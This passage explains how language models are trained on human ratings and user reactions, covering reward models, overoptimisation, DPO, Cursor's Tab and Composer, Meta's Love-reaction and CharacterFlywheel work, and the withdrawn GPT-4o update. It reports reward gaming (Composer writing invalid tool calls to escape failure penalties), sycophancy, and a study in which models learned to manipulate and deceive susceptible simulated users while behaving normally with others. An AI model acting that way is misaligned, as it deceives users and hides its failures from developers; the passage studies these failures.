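For overall quality, γ was 1, so the raters' inconsistency added as much variance as the real differences between summaries. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2/1.91, or 1.05, which saves about 5% of the ratings. Böhm and colleagues' reward had a linear correlation of about 0.53, for which the formula gives a saving of about 14%. Even a perfect automatic score would save only half, because it can't remove the raters' noise. Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using the same automatic score can guarantee a lower variance. In tests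 on summaries and on answers to questions, the actual savings were between 7% and 13%.

Asking a clearer question reduced the noise. When workers edited a summary to improve it, and the amount of editing served as the score, γ fell to 0.36. But each edit cost about 40 cents. For the same precision relative to the differences between summaries, a developer would need 1.36 edits for every two ratings. The edits would cost 54 cents and the ratings 30, so ratings were still better value, at least if both measure what the developer cares about.

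A reward model can save much more than 13% because, once training starts, nobody rates a sample of the policy's outputs to correct the model's predictions for bias.

### Raters who rewarded copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied reward models to a much larger system, OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Raters chose the best of four outputs for the same source, which spread the effort of reading the source over four outputs. A reward model trained on about 60,000 of these choices supplied rewards for 2 million training episodes on summaries, about 33 for each human choice.

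The study also compared direct and learned rewards in a controlled test, with a program that classifies product reviews standing in for the human rater. The task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone. Training a reward model on 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices worked nearly as well as using the program's score as the reward in every episode. Training ran for 2 million episodes, so the reward model needed 33 to 100 times fewer judgments. Unlike human raters, though, the program was perfectly consistent.

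The policy learned to write in a positive tone from only 5,000 choices by human raters. Raters preferred its text to the original model's about 86% of the time, and training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

Summaries were harder. The policies became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences but skipped irrelevant openings. Raters preferred these summaries to the human references, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some raters may also have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The policy had learned to produce what the raters preferred, but their standards differed from the researchers'. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but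 with the raters only 46%.

The news references were also often poor, so carelessness was only part of the reason. In the later study by Stiennon and colleagues, better-trained raters still gave the first three sentences of news articles 6.23 out of 7 and the references only 5.54. The researchers looked at 20 cases where the raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Thirteen of those references omitted a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

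### Closer supervision of raters

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained their system on Reddit posts, where copying the opening makes a poor summary. They also supervised the raters much more closely. New raters completed paid training that showed them the researchers' own choices and the reasons for some of them. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, checked agreement throughout the project and dismissed the weakest raters. Before reading a post, each rater wrote down what they understood from the summary alone, because ambiguities are easy to miss after reading the original.

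| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 60,000 | 64,832 |
| Summaries per choice | 4 | 2 |
| Training episodes | 2 million | 1 million |
| Agreement between researchers | About 60% | 73% |
| Agreement between raters and researchers | 46% | 77% |
| Agreement between researchers, corrected for chance | 47% | 46% |
| Agreement between raters and researchers, corrected for chance | 28% | 54% |

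The raw percentages aren't comparable, because random choices would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. The last two rows correct for this by subtracting chance agreement and dividing by the maximum possible agreement above chance. By this measure, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both studies, while the raters' agreement with them nearly doubled. The 77% comes from a subset of the comparisons, and the estimate for the full training set is 73%.

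Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times as large reached only 43%. For a policy with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%, or 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. This policy did almost as well on news articles as a model of the same size trained on news references, although it had never trained on news.

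The improvement over the 2019 study can't all be due to the raters, because the models were larger and the training method had also changed. The result also doesn't prove that comparisons are a better use of raters' time than writing references. A fair test would have required raters to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries for supervised training, which Stiennon and colleagues considered prohibitively expensive.

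Collecting more comparisons proved more useful than making each one more reliable. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one judgment per comparison to cover more summaries. Leaving out the less reliable raters didn't improve the reward model, and uncertain judgments were worth keeping.

Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, but having people rate summaries directly during training would have taken far longer. At one minute per summary, rating the million summaries of a single training run would take about 16,700 hours and cost $200,000 at $12 an hour, and the project trained at least six policies.

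The table shows how often different judges agreed with a rater's choice between two summaries by the same system.

| Judge | Summaries by a supervised model | Summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 69% | 60% |
| Largest reward model | 71% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 50% |

The reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did. Agreement was lower on the better system's summaries, probably because they were more alike in quality, and ROUGE predicted raters' choices on these summaries no better than chance. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

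### Training too hard against the reward model

The reward models matched raters on average but still made systematic mistakes. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model preferred it only 66% of the time. The smaller reward model usually scored a reference summary higher after the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end, even for posts that didn't ask for advice.

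Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when training exploits such mistakes. They trained several policies against an earlier reward model, allowing some to move much further from the starting model than others. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with further training, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell.

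The most heavily trained policy summarised a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It also used "postponees" for a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge, and it ended many summaries with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts. ROUGE was even easier to overoptimise: when the researchers sampled many summaries and kept the highest-scoring one, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

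The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r̂ is the predicted reward, p the current policy and p_ref the starting model, the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − β log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

The average of this logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In two of Stiennon and colleagues' runs, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the final divergence from 3.8 to 19.0. The policy that wrote "postponees" had reached a divergence of about 250.

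The policy that earns the highest penalised reward has a simple form:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies this formula to the earlier example in which the reward model gave a copied German headline a perfect score instead of a 0.

| β | Share of copied headlines | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
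| Starting policy | 1% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 83% | 0.98 | 0.15 |

As the penalty weakens, the predicted reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then falls sharply. A suitable penalty preserves most of the benefit, although it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. The developer can't locate the peak from the predicted reward and so has to ask people to judge outputs at several values of β.

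Fresh judgments can correct the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and their last on nearly 65,000, adding summaries from newer policies each time. Almost half of the comparisons added for the last version were between summaries by two policies trained against the previous version. They didn't test how much adding these judgments helped, but Ziegler and colleagues had run such a test on Reddit summaries. In 71% of comparisons, raters preferred a policy whose reward model received new judgments during training to one whose reward model was trained only on judgments of the original model's outputs. For the simpler task of writing in a given style, fresh judgments made no difference.

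### Training without a reward model

The formula for the best policy also suggests a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r̂(x, y) = β log [ p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output for a given source, so it cancels when two outputs are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore uses the policy's own probabilities in the Bradley-Terry loss. If raters preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

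L = −log σ( β log [ p(y₁ | x) / p_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log [ p(y₂ | x) / p_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

In the headline example with β = 0.1, the best policy raises the probability of B from 0.297 to 0.851 and lowers that of A from 0.495 to 0.071. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 3 higher for B than for A. Multiplying this difference by β gives 0.3, which equals the difference between their rewards of 0.9 and 0.6.

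DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning. It trains on stored comparisons, much as supervised learning trains on references, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. Reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' largest policy took about 320 GPU-days. DPO also keeps the main advantage of a reward model, which is that people judge only a fixed set of outputs.

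Training directly on raters' comparisons can't use source texts whose summaries no one has compared. With a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues could train on more than 270,000 Reddit posts, although raters had compared summaries of at most 65,000.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) examines mathematically when reinforcement learning on a reward model and DPO give different results. If the models can represent both the true reward and the best policy, both approaches reach that policy. If the policy model is too limited to represent the best policy, reinforcement learning on a correct reward model still finds the best one the model can represent, while DPO may find a worse one. This is because DPO fits the policy's probabilities to the comparisons, and in a limited model the policy that fits best isn't necessarily the one with the highest expected reward.

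That advantage depends on a correct reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was badly wrong about the outputs of their most heavily trained policy. A developer has to weigh the reward model's errors against the limits of DPO, and can't tell from the mathematics which matters more for a particular system. Some developers still choose reward models. Google's TranslateGemma team used several in 2026.

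According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, doesn't close the gap when the policy model is too limited. It also needs each new pair to be judged, either by people, in which case the cost again grows with the length of training, or by a model, which means the developer still needs a reward model.

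## Training on the reactions of chat and coding users

A popular product can collect more user reactions in a day than a paid team could supply in years. The cost of each rating then matters much less than what users are reacting to and whether a model can get more positive reactions without becoming more useful.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses programmers' reactions as direct rewards. Meta, whose chat users rarely react, trained a reward model to predict reactions and used the model's predictions as rewards instead.

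### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

The Cursor editor's Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

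Too many wrong suggestions interrupt the programmer, so the reward has to teach the model when to suggest nothing. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for making a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so the policy with the highest reward makes suggestions only above that threshold. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other parts of the code.

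This deduction of 0.25 in effect penalizes the policy for interrupting the programmer. The policy can avoid it by showing nothing, so the deduction changes what the policy learns, unlike a reward baseline.

The policy gradient requires reactions to the current policy's outputs, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before making the next update. Release and collection take one and a half to two hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive. Even if only one request in 100 led to a visible suggestion, Cursor would receive at least 250,000 reactions per cycle, about as many rewards as InstructGPT's whole training run used.

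The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The table illustrates this with an invented acceptance rate of 30% for the old model, because Cursor published only the relative changes.

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
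| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

On these numbers, the new model avoided almost a third of the unwanted suggestions. That is a benefit, but the model seems to have learned mainly when to withhold suggestions rather than how to write better code. The two releases being compared may also have differed in other ways.

A developer could get a similar effect with a separate model that predicts whether users will accept a suggestion and hides those they are unlikely to accept. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small model with 11 inputs and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the model that writes the suggestions, because that model already represents the code in far more detail than 11 numbers can.

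Code suggestions suit direct rewards better than summaries do. Programmers usually know what they were about to write and can check a short suggestion at a glance, whereas judging a summary requires reading the source as well. Programmers also rate every suggestion they see, because ignoring one counts as rejecting it, while few users give star ratings or thumbs. A bad exploratory suggestion wastes only a moment of the programmer's time.

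Acceptance is still an imperfect measure of quality, because a programmer may accept code and find a bug in it an hour later. Some acceptances may also be recorded as rejections. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to setting up this kind of training, describes a setup that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Someone who studies a long suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepts it would count as having rejected it.

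### Rewards for a coding agent

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks by editing files and running commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests the new version before releasing it. The test offers some protection against learning from malicious or careless users, a risk that led earlier researchers to prefer logged ratings.

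In live tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is so noisy that it requires large batches. A user's reaction to a long task also provides less information about each step than a reaction to a single suggestion provides about that suggestion.

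Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to write invalid calls for tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model succeeds at a kind of task one time in ten. Its average reward for attempting the task is −0.8. A discarded example causes no update, just like a reward of 0, so training favours the invalid call. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

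Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the model edited code, and adjusted the reward. Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns a reward of 0, but Cursor wants Tab to use that option.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work when real people supply the rewards, because people trying to get work done are stricter than a simulated test. This is plausible for failures that users notice and that lower the reward. User feedback wouldn't have corrected the clarifying questions, which carried no penalty for Composer, and it offers little protection when users enjoy behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

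### Predicting Love reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chat assistant, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that only about 0.1% of replies receive one. At that rate, even a large improvement is hard to detect. If two models' Love rates were 0.1% and 0.128%, a 28% relative improvement, a developer would need about 116,000 replies from each model for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the models instead wrote code suggestions that users accepted 30% and 38.4% of the time, also a 28% relative improvement, about 250 suggestions from each would be enough.

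Meta therefore trained a reward model on a million replies from its logs. Replies with Love reactions made up 10% of the data, far more than their natural share. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, takes up to ten turns of the conversation as input and predicts whether the user will add a Love reaction. Replies without one count as negative examples, including good replies to users who never use the reaction.

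Meta chose Love reactions partly because they were associated with users coming back. When the share of Love reactions on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for first-day use of the assistant, but it can't establish that better replies caused users to return. People who already like the product may be more likely both to add Love reactions and to come back.

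To test the reward model, Meta's researchers used it to score ten past versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when users had tried each version. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is high. The model may still not be able to predict one person's reaction to one reply, because differences between people and replies largely cancel out in averages over thousands of replies.

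None of the ten versions had been trained on the model's predictions, however. Meta next used the predictions as rewards for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, along with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. For each prompt, the Llama model wrote four replies and learned from the best one. Three versions of the assistant, differing only in the weight of the Love reward, then each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

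| Weight of the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in average helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain, 0.7% to 18.7%, is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many. The larger gain is about 280 extra Love reactions per million replies. More than 99.8% of replies still received none, so the result is weak evidence about whether most users were more satisfied.

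The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, though their average length hardly changed. Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual conversation. Both trained versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original did. In one example, the assistant answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. With the higher weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when a user's messages made no sense.

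This behaviour arose because users often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the logs, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward then goes to the farewell instead of the helpful messages before it. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it, but the safety scores of both trained versions still fell.

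The 0.3 weight led to mild overoptimisation, which Meta addressed by trying several weights and preferring the lower one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also suggests rewarding predicted Love reactions only when a reply is already helpful enough. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the conversation is ending but not when the user has just said hello.

### Four biases in chat reactions

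Another team at Meta reached a more negative conclusion about using such predictions as rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from comparisons by trained annotators. The team also trained models to predict user reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

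In a small study, these two predictions usually favoured the same versions as the annotators' reward model did. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the user-signal models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning:

- Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to an earlier question that made the answer possible. The model therefore favours long answers over clarifying questions, the opposite of the problem with Composer.
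- A thumbs-up often comes at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The model learns to reward flattery, much as the Love model rewarded goodbyes.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the activity. If romantic role-play gets more approval than image generation, a model can make good predictions by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- The user may already have been happy or annoyed before the latest reply. The model can predict the reaction from the user's earlier messages and pay little attention to the reply it is supposed to score.

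The last two biases can make a reward model look accurate on logged data. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 20% of role-play replies and 5% of generated images, whatever their quality. A model that outputs these two numbers predicts reactions better than one that always outputs the overall average. But it gives every reply to a given prompt the same score, so a policy can't learn anything useful from it.

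Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version, V12. They compared each new version with its predecessor by counting how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65% on conversations from real users. For V12, it rose to 70.7%, but on conversations from internal testers it fell to 43.7%. In the live test, the share of days on which people used the product rose by only 0.05%, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. V11 had raised these measures by 4.47% and 18.2%.

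The reward model that V12 overfitted seems to have been the one trained on annotators' comparisons, so V12 isn't direct evidence against thumbs-up rewards. But the team regarded users' reactions as even noisier than those comparisons. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and the gains in engagement returned.

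The team still uses predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation as extra scores in rejection sampling, where a model writes several replies to a prompt and reward models help choose one for later supervised training. Choosing the best of four replies can make a reply at most four times as common among the chosen replies as among the candidates, so a strange reply that appears once in 1,000 samples would appear at most four times in 1,000 choices. Repeating the process weakens this limit, because each round starts from a policy that the previous round changed. Meta's Love experiment also chose the best of four replies, but repeated this over about 10,000 training steps.

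Reward models also needed regular updates as the product and its users changed. A model trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of September's choices correctly but only 57.2% of October's. Adding October's comparisons to the training data raised its accuracy on October's choices to 72.1%. Training the policy on prompts from conversations with the latest version, instead of earlier ones, increased the amount of use among active users by 10.6% in a live test.

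Correcting the reward model isn't enough to prevent an unwanted habit if the training prompts contain the same habit. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy imitated the emojis in earlier turns of its training conversations.

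### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Thumbs reactions contributed to a more public failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

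OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with newer training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery.

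An extra reward can do this without changing the original one. Suppose, for example, that someone asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one.

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with thumbs weighted 0.4 | Total with thumbs weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

The main reward favours candour in both cases, but at the higher weight the policy receives more total reward by flattering the user. A small change in the weight can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

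OpenAI's usual checks didn't prevent the release. Before a launch, OpenAI tests the new model on a small number of users and looks at measures that include their thumbs votes. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in this test, so the test has the same bias as the reward. The translation experiments that used BLEU as both the reward and the final measure had the same weakness.

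OpenAI's staff also try out new models themselves, in what the company calls "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the incident, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of good results with users. The article attributes the flattery to overtraining on thumbs reactions. OpenAI's own account is more cautious, and because the company introduced several changes together, the incident can't show how much the thumbs reward contributed.

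### Simulated users who can be manipulated

A model might also learn ways to win approval that are less visible than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled everyday uses of an assistant. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved normally with everyone else.

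A developer could miss such behaviour. If it occurs in 2% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing no examples. Williams and colleagues also tested further safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Evidence from deployed assistants is much more limited. Meta found a more cheerful tone and unnecessary goodbyes in live tests, and OpenAI described a model that flattered its users. Neither company reported a model that identified susceptible people and treated them differently. The simulation shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond.

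### Learning from replies and corrections

A vote, like a star rating, doesn't show what was wrong with a reply. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, therefore use written comments instead of scores. Their method trains the model to reproduce each stored response when it receives both the original prompt and the comment that the response earned. Later, the developer gives the model a new prompt with a favourable comment, and the model writes a response that would be likely to earn it. If *c* is the comment, the trained policy is proportional to

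p_ref(y | x) P(c | x, y)

Here p_ref is the original policy and P is the probability that response *y* to prompt *x* would receive the comment. For example, the three translations of "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" have original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a reader would call them accurate with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.05, asking for an accurate translation changes the original probabilities to 0.26, 0.71 and 0.03. Unfavourable comments are useful too, because the model learns which responses receive them. Luo and colleagues report that the method matched or beat strong score-based methods in their pilot experiments.

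Users of a chat assistant often supply comments without being asked, because they respond to a bad answer in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this message without converting it into a score. They show the model the conversation together with the user's next message, and calculate how probable each token of the original reply would be with that extra information. Each token *i* then receives its own reward:

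Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

where *o* is the user's next message. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the probability of the following comma from 0.5 to 0.02. "YES" receives a reward of 0.15 and the comma receives −3.22. Training then discourages the unwanted continuation and keeps the answer, whereas a thumbs-down would have lowered the probability of both.

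If the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the probabilities should barely change, so the model should barely change either. The method needs a next message, so it could not use the roughly 6,000 of the dataset's 20,000 conversations that ended after one reply. The remaining 14,000 produced about 50,000 examples. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training four models on them.

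| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, DPO version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a language model rates the responses above those of another system. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, and these Arena-Hard prompts cover mathematics and coding. Most of the gains are small, and the model with the largest gain became slightly worse at hard prompts. The logged replies came from older OpenAI models, so the trained models learned from reactions to another system's mistakes. This makes any improvement more impressive, but nobody has yet shown that real users prefer the results. A model that follows every complaint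 might also learn to give in to users who are wrong.

Code editors can record the code that a programmer finally kept, which is more useful than a complaint. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo* with a code completion tool at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then waits until the programmer has finished working between those two pieces of code and takes the result as the correct answer. A language model shortens this code to the length of one suggestion, and further checks remove errors and private information such as passwords.

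The training used ordinary supervised learning on the 50,000 resulting examples. Some examples, at a ratio of about one to ten, taught the model to make no suggestion. A higher ratio made the model too reluctant to suggest anything.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, Tencent programmers | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Share of code written by the model, Tencent programmers | 35.2% | 38.3% |
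| Suggestions accepted, external users | 25.01% | 37.55% |
| Share of code written by the model, external users | 36.05% | 40.58% |

Among Tencent's programmers, both the acceptance rate and the share of code written by the model rose, so the model didn't improve only by withholding bad suggestions. Withholding bad suggestions seems to explain most of Cursor's gain. The Tencent figures cover five months in which the team kept changing how it selected and cleaned the data, so they don't isolate the effect of any one step.

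Tencent's method uses reference answers, which ratings were meant to replace, but it avoids the expense of commissioning them because programmers have to finish the code anyway. The method is harder to apply to chat, where few users would write a good summary after receiving a bad one. Even in programming, Dong and colleagues warn that the code someone keeps may be a quick workaround, which the model will then learn to suggest.
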